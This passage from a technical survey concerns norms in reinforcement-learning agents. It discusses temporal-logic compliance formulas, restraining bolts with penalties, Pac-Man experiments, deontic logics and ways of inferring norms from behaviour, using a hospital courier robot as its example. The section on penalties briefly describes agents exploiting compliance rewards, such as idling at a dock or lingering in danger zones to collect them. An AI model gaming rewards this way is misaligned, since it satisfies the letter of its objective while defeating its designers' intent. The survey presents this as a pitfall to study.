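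| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The organisation's run satisfies the third, as it should.

Governatori anticipated this reply and conceded that the paradox defeats only one translation, and that someone could write formulas for the lawful runs after identifying them. Governatori considers this useless, because people must first do the legal reasoning, and because checking a system against formulas derived from its own runs always succeeds. The second objection applies to extraction too, because a formula learned from the courier's runs will be true of those runs. It becomes informative only when someone compares it with the hospital's rules or checks it on new runs.

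### Obligation operators and compliance formulas

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) distinguishes two ways of representing a norm. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that behaves like "it is obligatory that". An implicit representation is a formula that is true of exactly the runs that comply with the norm. For "p is obligatory when q", this formula is G(q → p).

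They prove that no explicit representation exists:

1. Suppose an LTL formula O(p, q) means "p is obligatory when q" and is true of exactly the runs that comply.
2. Take a run that complies. O(p, q) is true of it.
3. The negation ¬O(p, q) must mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission.
4. No run can violate a permission, so every run complies with it. Therefore ¬O(p, q) is also true of the run.
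5. A formula and its negation are now both true of the same run, which is impossible.

Step 4 assumes that permissions, like obligations, are true exactly when they are complied with. Without this assumption, G(q → p) still works as a test of compliance, but its negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), means that a violation occurs, not that p is optional. The theorem therefore rules out any translation that uses temporal logic's negation to negate obligations. A genuine obligation operator requires a different logic, such as the one that *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies to an agent's policies.

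For the implicit approach, Neufeld and colleagues provide an algorithm. It starts from norms in a defeasible deontic logic, where a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. For every combination of propositions, a theorem prover determines which obligations apply, and the algorithm marks the combinations that violate one. The compliance formula then excludes all the marked combinations. With *dirty*, *ward* and *emergency*, there are eight combinations. If the hospital allows dirty robots into the ward in emergencies, only one is bad:

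G ¬(dirty ∧ ward ∧ ¬emergency)

The published version of the formula lists only the propositions that are true in a bad combination. Here that would give G ¬(dirty ∧ ward), which cancels the exception, so the formula must also list the false propositions. The number of combinations doubles with each new proposition.

Neufeld and colleagues conclude that compliance formulas are a viable way to impose many sets of norms on an agent, but that some norms cannot be imposed this way. One difficulty is expressing norms about actions, because labels usually describe only states. In their test game, where a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and takes them to market, they had to express "extract wood" as "at a tree now and at wood in the next step". A ban on this also stops the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying. Labelling actions as well as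 states avoids this problem, but the problem posed by contrary-to-duty obligations is harder to fix.

### Leaving and reporting after a breach

Suppose the hospital adds a rule for robots that have entered the ward unwashed: they must leave and report the incident within two steps. Let *breach* be true at the step when a dirty robot enters the ward. The new norm is

G(breach → (X(¬ward ∨ X ¬ward) ∧ X(report ∨ X report)))

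If *repair* stands for everything after the arrow, this is G(breach → repair). For a robot that starts its shift clean and outside the ward, the washing norm is G ¬breach. LTLf can thus express each norm separately, apart from a problem at the end of the trace. If the shift ends at the moment of the breach, there is no next step, so the robot fails a duty it had no time to perform.

Combining the two norms causes a problem. A run without breaches automatically satisfies G(breach → repair), so requiring both formulas is the same as requiring only G ¬breach. Neufeld and colleagues prove this for contrary-to-duty obligations in general. They also prove a converse, that if complying with the second norm excuses a violation of the first, the first usually adds nothing. Under G(breach → repair) alone, the courier may enter the ward dirty on every round, provided it leaves and reports each time.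 In a similar puzzle that deontic logicians call the "gentle murder", someone who murders ought to do it gently, but this doesn't make gentle murder acceptable.

In the merchant game, bandits attack in dangerous areas. A "pacifist" merchant must avoid these areas and, if it enters one, hand over its goods instead of fighting. It can't reach the market without crossing one dangerous area, but it can avoid a second. The intended behaviour is to cross the first and avoid the second, but neither the strict formula nor the weaker one produces it. Under the strict formula, the merchant can never leave the area around its home. Under the weaker formula, its best route crosses both dangerous areas.

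Three formulas like those of Alechina and colleagues could sort the courier's runs into those with no breach, those with only repaired breaches, and those with an unrepaired breach. But someone would still have to specify that the first group is best and the last is worst. Neufeld (2023) notes in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a formula is either true or false of a run, so it can't express how much the run violates a set of norms. A run with one unrepaired breach would be in the same group as a run with fifty.

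LDLf makes the trigger easier to express. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) shows that an LDLf formula can refer to the status of another constraint, such as "violated", and use it to activate a new one. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) points out that a simple version of such a formula also accepts compensation that came before the violation, so a courier could report first and break the rule later. A second version requires the compensation to come afterwards. Neither version ranks avoiding a violation above compensating for one.

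Contrary-to-duty obligations are common in practice. In a driving example from AIhub, a driver must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind gets too close, the driver must slow down to leave more room in front. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds such obligations in the Act, including some that apply when a condition no longer holds.

### An exception for emergencies

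Now suppose the hospital permits a dirty courier to enter the ward in an emergency, for example to deliver a defibrillator. The exception can go inside the washing norm:

G(waste → ((¬ward ∨ emergency) W wash))

This formula allows the right runs in most cases, but it doesn't record the permission. The formula would be the same if nobody had granted an exception and the rule had never covered emergencies. It is also true of a courier that always stays outside during emergencies, so it doesn't show whether that courier may enter.

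The formula also allows no time for the robot to leave. If the emergency ends while the dirty robot is still in the ward, the formula becomes false at once. The hospital would need another rule setting how long the robot has to get out.

Some permissions depend on others, as in the third rule of Governatori's privacy law. Suppose the courier may use the ward's lift only when it is permitted to enter the ward. With the *dirty* flag, the resulting formula is

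G((dirty ∧ ¬emergency) → ¬lift)

This repeats the conditions for entering the ward, but it doesn't record that the rule for the lift depends on the rule for the ward. If the hospital later removes the emergency exception, someone has to find and correct both formulas.

### Hygiene against urgency

Conflicts between norms are a problem even when each norm has a simple formula. Suppose the courier must reach the ward within two steps of an urgent call:

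G(urgent → X(ward ∨ X ward))

A dirty courier five steps from the wash station can't satisfy both this norm and the washing norm. The conjunction of the two formulas therefore becomes false and stays false for the rest of the shift. An agent trained only to satisfy the conjunction then has no reason to follow either norm.

Neufeld's dissertation suggests making the less important norm apply only when the more important one is not in force. If hygiene comes first, this gives

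G((urgent ∧ ¬dirty) → X(ward ∨ X ward))

The contradiction is gone, but the formula now exempts too many cases. If the wash station is on the way to the ward, a dirty courier can wash at the first step and arrive at the second, yet the formula doesn't require it to go to the ward at all. A more exact version would have to list the positions from which the courier can wash in time. The formula also no longer shows the ranking, since a rule meant only for clean robots would produce the same formula.

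### Penalties for violations

Methods that instead translate norms into policies can handle these cases by keeping the norms separate. The original version of one such method, the restraining bolt, rewards an agent for satisfying temporal formulas. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* why this can backfire with conditional norms. A courier that never visits the waste room satisfies the washing norm at every step, so it could collect rewards by staying at its dock.

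They calculate the effect in a small version of the merchant game, where a norm forbids extracting wood and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward for compliance must exceed 103.1 per step to make the merchant leave the wood alone. But if the reward is 60.0 or more, the merchant does better by lingering in a dangerous area to collect more of it, so no reward prevents both behaviors.

Their normative restraining bolts therefore penalise violations instead. For the washing norm, the violation formula is

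F(waste ∧ (¬wash U ward))

An automaton tracks the violation formula of each norm. If rᵢ is the penalty for norm i, the agent's reward at each step becomes

R′ = R − Σ rᵢ, summed over the norms violated at that step

The approach goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation necessarily brings a sanction. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes a later logic that labels each violation with the norm that was violated, so it can handle contrary-to-duty obligations.

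Once the automaton for an ordinary violation formula reaches its "violated" state, it stays there, so the agent would receive no further penalties after its first violation. Normative restraining bolts therefore reset the automaton. For a norm that remains in force, such as the washing norm, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, which is similar to a technique that Kasenberg and Scheutz use. The courier's automaton returns to "dirty", and each further step in the ward brings another penalty.

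Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on the merchant with three kinds of norm:

- **Contrary-to-duty obligation:** Entering a dangerous area cost 5 points, and failing to hand over the goods when attacked there cost 120. The merchant handed over its goods in the first area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second.
- **Exception:** Extracting wood cost 100 points, but a merchant with no wood received 100 points for extracting some, which cancelled the penalty. The merchant extracted wood exactly once.
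- **Deadline:** Failing to reach the market before sunset cost 50 points. The merchant took a shorter and less profitable route.

These penalties were chosen by trial and error. The courier's emergency exception would work like the merchant's, with a reward that cancels the penalty for entering dirty.

### Ranked norms

The following year, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced trial and error with a calculation in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. They treat each norm as a separate objective with its own value function, which gives the expected discounted number of violations. They define norms as non-conflicting if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all of them. They prove that, in this case, a single policy minimises the expected discounted violations of every norm.

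Discounting weakens this guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.9, violations seven and eight steps from now count as 0.48 and 0.43 of a present violation, or 0.91 in total. A policy that minimises discounted violations may therefore accept both to avoid one now.

When norms conflict, a person ranks them. The best policy minimises violations of the top norm and, among the policies that do so, minimises violations of the next norm, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists, and they compute the smallest penalties that make it optimal.

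In one test, the norm of reaching the market before sunset ranked above the norm of avoiding dangerous areas. The merchant crossed one dangerous area to arrive on time and avoided the other, even though the route through it offered more resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller penalty because each penalty has to offset what the merchant would gain from that violation. A translator therefore could not infer the ranking from the penalties, even if it recovered both exactly.

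Separate value functions also allow a norm to be switched on or off without retraining. In another test, permission to extract wood began only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone and extracted wood from the second.

Finding the two penalties in the sunset test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the game is small enough for its action values to fit in a table.

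### Pac-Man with deep networks

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extended normative restraining bolts to deep reinforcement learning. It used PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate action values with a neural network. The network receives the game state and the current state of every norm's automaton, so a courier trained this way would receive its *dirty* flag as an input.

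The test environment was a *Pac-Man* maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each. The norms were:

- *vegan*: don't eat ghosts
- *vegetarian*: don't eat ghosts, except that eating the blue one is permitted
- *hungry*: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100
- *penalty*: after eating a ghost, stop for one turn

Penalties can't feasibly be calculated exactly in this environment, so Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials with different penalties for each set of norms. They also gave up strict rankings of norms. If avoiding collisions strictly outranked everything else, a self-driving car would never drive, since any trip carries some risk. Their scoring instead lets a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a slight loss on a more important one.

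They then trained 20 policies for each set of norms and ran each policy for 10,000 games. These are the results for the algorithm that had done better in preliminary tests:

| Norms in training | Algorithm | Violations per game without norms | Violations per game with norms | Games won with norms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *vegan* | DQN | 3.71 | 0.009 | 93 |
| *vegetarian* | DQN | 1.85 | 0.053 | 90 |
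| *hungry* | PPO | 0.73 | 0.056 | 83 |
| *hungry* and *vegan* | PPO | *hungry* 0.73, *vegan* 3.64 | *hungry* 0.036, *vegan* 1.03 | 82 |
| *hungry*, *vegan* and *penalty* | PPO | *hungry* 0.73, *vegan* 3.64, *penalty* 3.39 | *hungry* 0.033, *vegan* 1.10, *penalty* 0.003 | 90 |

The *hungry* and *vegan* norms conflict, because Pac-Man has to eat one ghost to satisfy *hungry*. An agent that always satisfies *hungry* therefore violates *vegan* at least once per game, and PPO came close to this minimum. DQN, by contrast, violated *hungry* in 41 per cent of games. Compliance also reduced the score. Under the *vegan* norm, DQN's average fell from 1,490 to 869 points, largely because it could no longer earn points by eating ghosts.

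DQN also learned the first three sets of norms from screen images, with 0.0009 violations per game for *vegan*, 0.10 for *vegetarian* and 0.14 for *hungry*. Training from images failed for the sets with conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between missing a chance to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty. A labelling function still supplied the propositions for the automata in the image tests.

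### Norms that a policy sometimes breaks

If training attaches a penalty to a norm, the best policy violates the norm whenever the gain from doing so exceeds the penalty. Suppose the courier robot loses 3.8 points for each step it spends in the ward while dirty, and a delivery takes one step. Going back to wash usually loses it fewer than 3.8 points through delay, so it washes first. For an urgent delivery, the delay would lose it 6 points, so it does better by going straight in.

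If 2 per cent of dirty arrivals are urgent and each shift has ten dirty arrivals, then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, of shifts contain at least one breach. The strict washing norm is false of these shifts, so a method that accepts only formulas true of every run would discard the norm, even though training included exactly this norm.

A method that looks for an exact description would instead find

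G((dirty ∧ ¬urgent) → ¬ward)

This formula contains an exception for urgent deliveries that nobody granted. A courier with permission to enter could produce the same runs. A developer could distinguish the two cases by moving the wash station in a simulator, which changes how much washing first delays the delivery. A courier with permission receives no net penalty for entering unwashed, so it should enter even when washing would cause only a short delay. A courier without permission should turn back to wash when the delay would lose it less than 3.8 points. This test works only if the policy responds sensibly to the new layout.

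Formulas with probability thresholds, like those PriTL learns, can allow occasional violations, but they don't distinguish random violations from those that increase reward. A list of violation formulas with penalties, as in a restraining bolt, would better describe a policy that sometimes violates norms. Behaviour would determine these penalties only within a range, as with the norm weights that Kasenberg and Scheutz inferred.

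If the penalty for a breach exceeds every possible gain, the courier never chooses to enter the ward dirty, and the strict washing norm describes it correctly. But its recorded runs contain no evidence about the duty to leave and report after a breach. Simulated runs that start with the courier already dirty in the ward would help only if its training covered that situation. The *Pac-Man* agents could learn the *penalty* norm alongside *vegan* because *hungry* gave them a reason to eat a ghost in almost every game.

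## Telling norms from habits and goals

Suppose a hospital's courier robot always keeps to the left wall of the corridor, so every run satisfies G(corridor → left). The formula is a norm only if the hospital has a rule that robots keep left so that beds can pass. If the robot keeps left because most of the doors are on that side, which makes it quicker, keeping left is a means to a goal. If either side would have worked as well and training happened to settle on the left, it is a habit.

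Researchers have tried to distinguish norms from habits and goals by looking at the rewards an agent maximises, the behaviour of the agents around it, and what people demand of one another.

### Obligation as the best action

One proposal is that an agent ought to do whatever is true under all its best actions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, turn this idea into a deontic logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU). In EAU, time branches like a tree. A moment is a state at a particular time, a history is one complete run through the tree, and an action K is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. The value of an action is

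Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′)

where m is the present moment, the sum covers the moments m′ that can come next, and the maximum covers the actions K′ available at m′. If the value of a history is its discounted sum of rewards, the best actions in EAU are the same as those of the best policy in the MDP.

The formula [α cstit: φ] means that agent α "sees to it" that φ. It is true if φ holds in every history of the action α takes. The formula ⊗[α cstit: φ] means that α ought to see to it that φ, and is true if φ holds in every history of every optimal action. φ is a formula of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts probability bounds on temporal formulas, as in P≥0.5[F ward].

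Suppose the courier can keep left or right at the start of a corridor. Keeping left leads with equal probability to a punctual delivery worth 10 or a late one worth 5, so its value is 7.5. Keeping right leads to a junction with two routes. One is worth 7 for certain, and the other is worth 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise, or 6.8 on average. Keeping right therefore has a value of 7, and the courier ought to keep left. It has no obligation to be punctual, since keeping left doesn't guarantee that, but it ought to ensure a probability of at least 0.5 of being punctual. (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the same numbers in an abstract example.)

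EAU has an obligation operator, which LTL lacks. Denying an obligation gives a permission. EAU can also express duties that apply after an agent makes a mistake. For example, if the courier wrongly goes right, it ought to take the route worth 7.

The best argument for this approach is that a designer who chooses a reward function also chooses values, often without noticing. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a self-driving car that is permitted to put other people at risk to reduce the risk to its passengers. Other drivers and the designer would want to know this, but they couldn't easily see it in a table of rewards. A logical derivation from the rewards and the environment would prove that the car has this permission.

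To check an obligation, their program finds the optimal first actions, removes all other first actions from the model and runs the model checker PRISM on what remains. The agent's later choices stay open, so a formula such as P≥0.9[G left] fails if the courier could still switch to the right later, even if that would be a bad choice. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses a later version of EAU, in which an obligation covers everything that holds when the agent follows its optimal policy throughout. If the courier's best policy always keeps left, the courier must then keep left for the whole shift.

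An agent has too many obligations to list. Even with a low limit on length, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas could generate more than 100,000 formulas, and most of the valid ones they sampled at random were trivial. In their test environment, a small grid with a cliff, one trivial obligation concerned the probability of staying inside a wall until falling off the cliff. They therefore built a search tool that learns which obligations a designer finds interesting. The designer scores ten random valid obligations from 0 to 100, then scores new suggestions over 20 rounds while a statistical model learns to predict the scores.

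Four graduate students who tried the tool gave its final suggestions an average score of 66, compared with 13 for random valid obligations. One suggestion was that the agent ought to reach state 15 with a probability of at least 0.6. State 15 is next to the start, and a chosen move succeeds with probability 0.7, so this obligation describes little more than the direction of the first step. The students found such formulas informative about the agent, but that does not show that the formulas are norms.

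The main objection to EAU is that it makes whatever maximises reward obligatory, as do methods that derive norms from Q-values. In the corridor example, a difference of 0.5 in value creates a duty to keep left that is as strict as a duty to protect patients. EAU also makes tautologies obligatory. It does not allow obligations to conflict, so it cannot represent a courier torn between hygiene and urgency.

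EAU derives obligations without using the trained network, which is a further difficulty for translation. If training fails and the courier keeps right, EAU still gives it an obligation to keep left. The obligation is useful for judging a policy, but it describes the reward function and the building rather than what the policy has learned.

### A norm kept apart from the mission

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement* separates the robot's mission from its norms, so an action doesn't become a duty just because it earns a high reward. The reward covers only the mission, such as making deliveries quickly. A person writes the norm as an obligation with a probability bound λ, for example P≥0.85[¬hazard U goal]. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm. In each state, it discards actions that would reduce the probability of satisfying the formula to less than λ, then picks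 the most rewarding of the remaining actions. It stops when no single change improves the policy.

The resulting policy may not be the best one that satisfies the norm, because an improvement may require several changes at once. The algorithm found the best policy in an environment with four states but got stuck in one with six. Adding random choices helped it escape, but for the hazard norm it reached the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

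This separation raises the question of where the norm comes from. In EAU, an obligation has to follow from some utility, so norm-abiding behaviour must maximise a second, hidden reward. Rewards for single states can't capture some temporal norms, so for those norms the utility has to belong to whole histories. Someone must then decide which histories deserve high utility, and the natural way to specify this is a logical rule, which is the norm itself. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement* acknowledges that this circularity seems to make the hidden utility unnecessary, even though these logics are based on deriving obligations from utilities. The designer has to learn the norm from whoever sets it, such as a hospital that wants robots on the left.

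### Evidence from other agents

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that learn norms by watching others, as a newcomer to the hospital could learn its rules by watching the porters. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests but share a set of norms. When several agents give something up to behave in the same way, a shared norm is a good explanation.

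Their prohibitions consist of a set of actions and a result those actions must not bring about. For the courier, a prohibition could rule out moving into a ward cell while *dirty* is true. Obligations have a precondition, a postcondition and a duration τ. In their simulation, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted must clean it within 20 steps. The courier's duty to wash within two steps of leaving waste behind would also fit this form.

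The learner starts with a probability P(ν) for each possible norm ν and updates it after every action a that it observes in a state s:

P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

new P(ν) ∝ P(a | s, ν) · old P(ν)

Q^ν is the value of the action to an agent that aims to obey the norm ν, so it includes a penalty for violating ν. The first line means agents usually choose good actions but sometimes worse ones.

Suppose the learner gives the norm "don't use the right side" a probability of 0.05 and watches a porter who always keeps left. Suppose also that the right side is quicker and has a value of 3, while the left side has a value of 1. Without the norm, the porter would keep left with probability 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. With a penalty of 4 for violating the norm, the value of the right side drops to −1, and the probability rises to 0.88. Each time the porter keeps left, the odds in favour of the norm increase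 by a factor of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. If the left side is quicker and the values are swapped, the factor is only 1.13.

| Times the porter has kept left | P(norm) if right is quicker | P(norm) if left is quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 48 | above 0.99 | 0.95 |

Three inconvenient trips provide as much evidence as 48 convenient ones. The last row also shows that the learner can infer a norm that doesn't exist. Under the model, a porter without a norm chooses the slower side on 12 per cent of trips, so a porter who simply never makes that mistake appears to be following a norm. A trained policy that always takes its best action would cause the same error.

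Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their learner in a simulated community that harvests apples and has to keep a river clean. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms, and the learner considered 68 possible ones. It accepted a norm once that norm's probability reached 0.95. The table shows the averages after 300 steps. The last two columns are rough counts estimated from the recall and precision.

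| Norms in force | Recall | Precision | Norms accepted | False norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 13 | 9 |

The learner found most of the real norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn from sanctions without a model needed millions. But it also accepted about ten false norms, however many real ones there were. This suggests that most of the false norms came from the environment and the method. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became that polluted, which meant nobody ever moved under those conditions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

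Some false norms overlapped with real ones. The learner updates each norm as if it were the only one in force, so evidence for a rule about 30 per cent pollution also counts towards a rule about 40 per cent. The learner also underrated a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaners in apples but often failed to reach them in time, and the learner's belief in that norm averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps.

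In another experiment, three learners started with no established norms and came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. On a social view of norms, these were not necessarily mistakes. If the hospital's staff get used to robots on the left and begin to expect them there, a habit from training can become a norm without anyone planning it.

### Routes not taken

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) looks for norms by comparing what agents do with what they could have done. The method requires a plan library that breaks each task into smaller ones. A plan recogniser works out which goal an observed agent is pursuing, and a planner generates every other way to reach that goal from the same starting point. Tasks or states that appear in these alternatives but never in the observed plans are possible prohibitions. Those that appear in every observed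 plan for a task are possible obligations. For example, if travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, a rule against travelling through London would explain why.

A single violation would eliminate a real norm under this scheme, so an extended version counts the cases for and against each norm. Suppose porters can use either side of a corridor and keep left on 98 of 100 trips. The prohibition on the right side has 98 cases for it and 2 against, a ratio of 49. The method keeps the prohibition if this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. For obligations, the published algorithm never increases the count of cases against, so a task that agents perform even once can remain on the list.

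The basic method proposes a prohibition only if an alternative existed, but it can propose an obligation even when there was none, such as walking down the only corridor. The extended version drops this condition and accepts every prohibition with no cases against it, even if no alternative plan ever included the forbidden task or state. Oren and Meneguzzi note that such results may reflect conventions, a lack of other options, or options with higher utility, and they leave action costs to later work. As a result, the method would infer a prohibition on the right side of the corridor even if porters avoided it only because it was slower. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner at least gives such evidence less weight.

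Social evidence is also weaker when agents share a trained policy. If ten couriers run copies of the same network, all ten will keep left because of a single training run. An observer who counts them as ten independent cases would mistake this for a widespread custom. Evidence that the hospital has a norm must come from agents that learned to keep left separately, and preferably from people.

### What people demand of one another

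Even independent agents may do the same thing without following a norm. Many people put milk in their coffee, but as Malle and colleagues point out, they don't demand it of each other, so this is a common preference. People do demand that others queue for coffee, so queueing is a norm. By this criterion, keeping left is a norm if staff would object to a robot on the right.

Malle and colleagues list six properties that an artificial agent's representation of norms should capture. A policy, together with a simulator to run it in, could reveal only some of them:

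| Property | What a policy could reveal |
|---|---|
| Type: prescription, prohibition or permission | Whether it always, never or sometimes takes an action, but not whether an occasional action is permitted or a violation |
| Context sensitivity | Which conditions switch the behaviour on and off |
| Prevalence in the community | Nothing |
| Degree of demand, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" | How much reward it gives up to comply, but not how strongly people insist |
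| Resolution of conflicts according to demand | Which rule gives way when it can't satisfy both |
| Organisation into a network of core and peripheral norms | Which rules apply in the same contexts, but not which ones people consider central |

A policy shows context sensitivity more fully than any other property of norms. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms people named applied to only one scene. A translator that leaves out context would therefore get most human norms wrong.

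The main strength of these criteria is that they explain why observing behaviour isn't enough to identify a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Malle and colleagues suggest looking at what people give up by behaving this way and how it benefits others. People who queue give up being served at once, which everyone would prefer, and their waiting helps the people in front. People also scold those who jump the queue, and this disapproval is even clearer evidence of a norm.

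Developers can measure some of these losses more precisely than an observer at the beach can. If they know which rewards belong to the courier's mission, they can calculate what it loses by keeping left. Suppose the right side would save 20 seconds per trip and the courier still keeps left. Either training included a penalty for using the right side, or the courier never learned that the right side is quicker. If the left side is quicker, the courier loses nothing, and keeping left is no evidence of a norm. Prohibitions are also easier to study in a policy than in people. Someone who obeys a prohibition often does nothing that an observer could notice, but developers can compute how likely a policy is to take the forbidden action in any state.

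The psychological criteria may demand too much. Malle and colleagues count an agent as complying with a norm only if it knows that others follow and demand the behaviour, and acts for that reason. A courier that learned to wash because of penalties would not qualify, however reliably it washes. If translation required this kind of compliance, almost no reinforcement-learning policy would contain norms to extract.

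Their definition of a norm itself is less demanding, since it refers to the community and not to the robot's reasons. "Robots keep left" can be a norm of the hospital even if the courier keeps left by accident. A translator can then tell from the policy that the courier conforms to the rule, but must ask the staff whether the rule exists. Malle and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for building agents, in which people supply an initial set of norms and the agent updates it through instruction, observation and feedback.

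### Obligations from demonstrations

Most of the methods so far either require a person to state the norm or treat it as a hypothesis about other agents. Scheutz and Little instead extract explicit obligations and permissions from demonstrations of a task. If the demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the learner records it as obligatory. If they take different actions, it records all of them as permitted. It treats unobserved actions as forbidden until it gets evidence to the contrary.

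An agent trained by Q-learning produced the demonstrations in their first experiment, so the learner was in effect translating a policy. The agent had to walk through a simulated supermarket to fetch a basket. It lost 1 point per step and 50 for each norm violation, and gained 1,000 for reaching the basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 states where the agent had a choice.

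A new agent that obeyed these rules completed the task almost every time from the start, while an unrestricted one needed about 1,500 training episodes to become reliable. But the supermarket had far fewer than 278 norms, and most of the obligations were probably just steps on a short route to the basket. A policy that always takes the same action in each state would never produce a permission, and the courier's habit of keeping left would become a separate obligation in each cell of the corridor.

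A second algorithm looks for more general obligations by comparing complete demonstrations. It has three steps:

1. Find the places that all demonstrations pass through, in order.
2. Compare the propositions true at each of these places with those true at the next.
3. If a proposition p has become true, propose FO(p), "at some point, p is obligatory". If it has become false, propose FO(¬p).

Scheutz and Little applied this to two trips with different shopping lists. Both trips passed through the place where shoppers collect a basket, and *has basket* became true there, so the algorithm proposed that shoppers must get a basket at some point. It also proposed that they must put items in the basket, pay and reach the exit. The order of the places allows it to combine the proposals into one formula, for example

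F(O has_basket ∧ F O paid)

These obligations are much easier to read than instructions for individual cells, and they could carry over to a supermarket with a different layout. However, they closely match the subtasks the demonstrating agent was rewarded for. The algorithm cannot distinguish paying, which is both a goal of the task and a social norm, from getting a basket, which is only a convenient way to carry the shopping. The simulator also monitored norms against colliding with other shoppers, blocking the exit and leaving a cart unattended. None of these appeared among the general obligations, because obeying them doesn't make a proposition change between two shared places.

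For the same reason, the algorithm would ignore the courier's left-wall habit, since *left* stays true all along the corridor. It would do less well with the washing norm. If two shifts pass through the wash station and *dirty* becomes false there, it would propose FO(¬dirty), "at some point, the robot must be clean". A courier could satisfy this by washing after entering the ward.

### Constraints with exceptions

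Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, infer norms from the difference between what would best achieve a goal and what experts do. Their system, SYMPLEX, trains an agent by deep Q-learning to reach the goal, then looks for an action that is optimal under the agent's learned policy but appears in no expert demonstration. This action becomes the first example of forbidden behaviour. ACUITY, a program that learns logical rules from examples, generalises it into a rule. SYMPLEX then adds a penalty for breaking the rule to the agent's reward, retrains the agent and repeats the process.

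In a traffic simulation, the agent at first had no reason to stay on the road or stop at traffic lights. By comparing the agent's choices with the experts' driving, SYMPLEX learned that it is invalid to leave the road or to enter a junction on a red light. The rules apply to any location, but they use propositions such as *onRoad* and *atJunction*, so the vocabulary must already contain these concepts.

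Deane and Ray then added a pothole that blocked the road, along with expert demonstrations of driving around it. A strict rule against leaving the road would have prevented the car from reaching its goal. SYMPLEX learned another rule that kept the car out of the pothole, and gave this rule a larger penalty than the older one. The car then left the road briefly, incurring the smaller penalty, and continued to its goal.

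This produces the right behaviour, but the written rules don't contain the exception. They forbid both leaving the road and entering the pothole, and only the penalties determine which rule the agent breaks. Since newer rules receive larger penalties, a rule can outrank another just because SYMPLEX learned it later. A person can correct this by rejecting the original rule and directing ACUITY towards one that mentions potholes. The new rule would permit leaving the road to avoid a pothole, instead of treating it as the violation with the smaller penalty.

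A developer could also apply SYMPLEX's comparison to the courier, using its recorded runs as the expert demonstrations and training a second agent on delivery rewards alone. If the second agent also kept left, SYMPLEX would find no constraint, and keeping left would count as a means to the goal. If the second agent used the right side, SYMPLEX would propose a prohibition on using it. That prohibition might come from a penalty in the courier's training, but it might also be a false alarm, because a courier that had never discovered that the right side was quicker would produce the same recordings.

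## Testing an extracted norm

The simplest test of a formula, whatever method produced it, is to run the policy again and count violations. A count of zero doesn't rule out rare violations, and the policy may satisfy the formula for reasons unrelated to the norm.

### Runs without a violation

Suppose the courier robot completes n shifts without breaking the washing norm. If it breaks the norm in a fraction p of shifts, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

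p ≈ 3/n

so 3/n is an upper limit on the violation rate, with 95 per cent confidence. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a series of operations without complications that a technique is safe. For the courier, 300 clean shifts leave room for a violation rate of 1 per cent. A robot that works one shift a day could then enter the ward dirty on three or four days a year. If a finite model of the hospital exists, exact model checking can replace this estimate.

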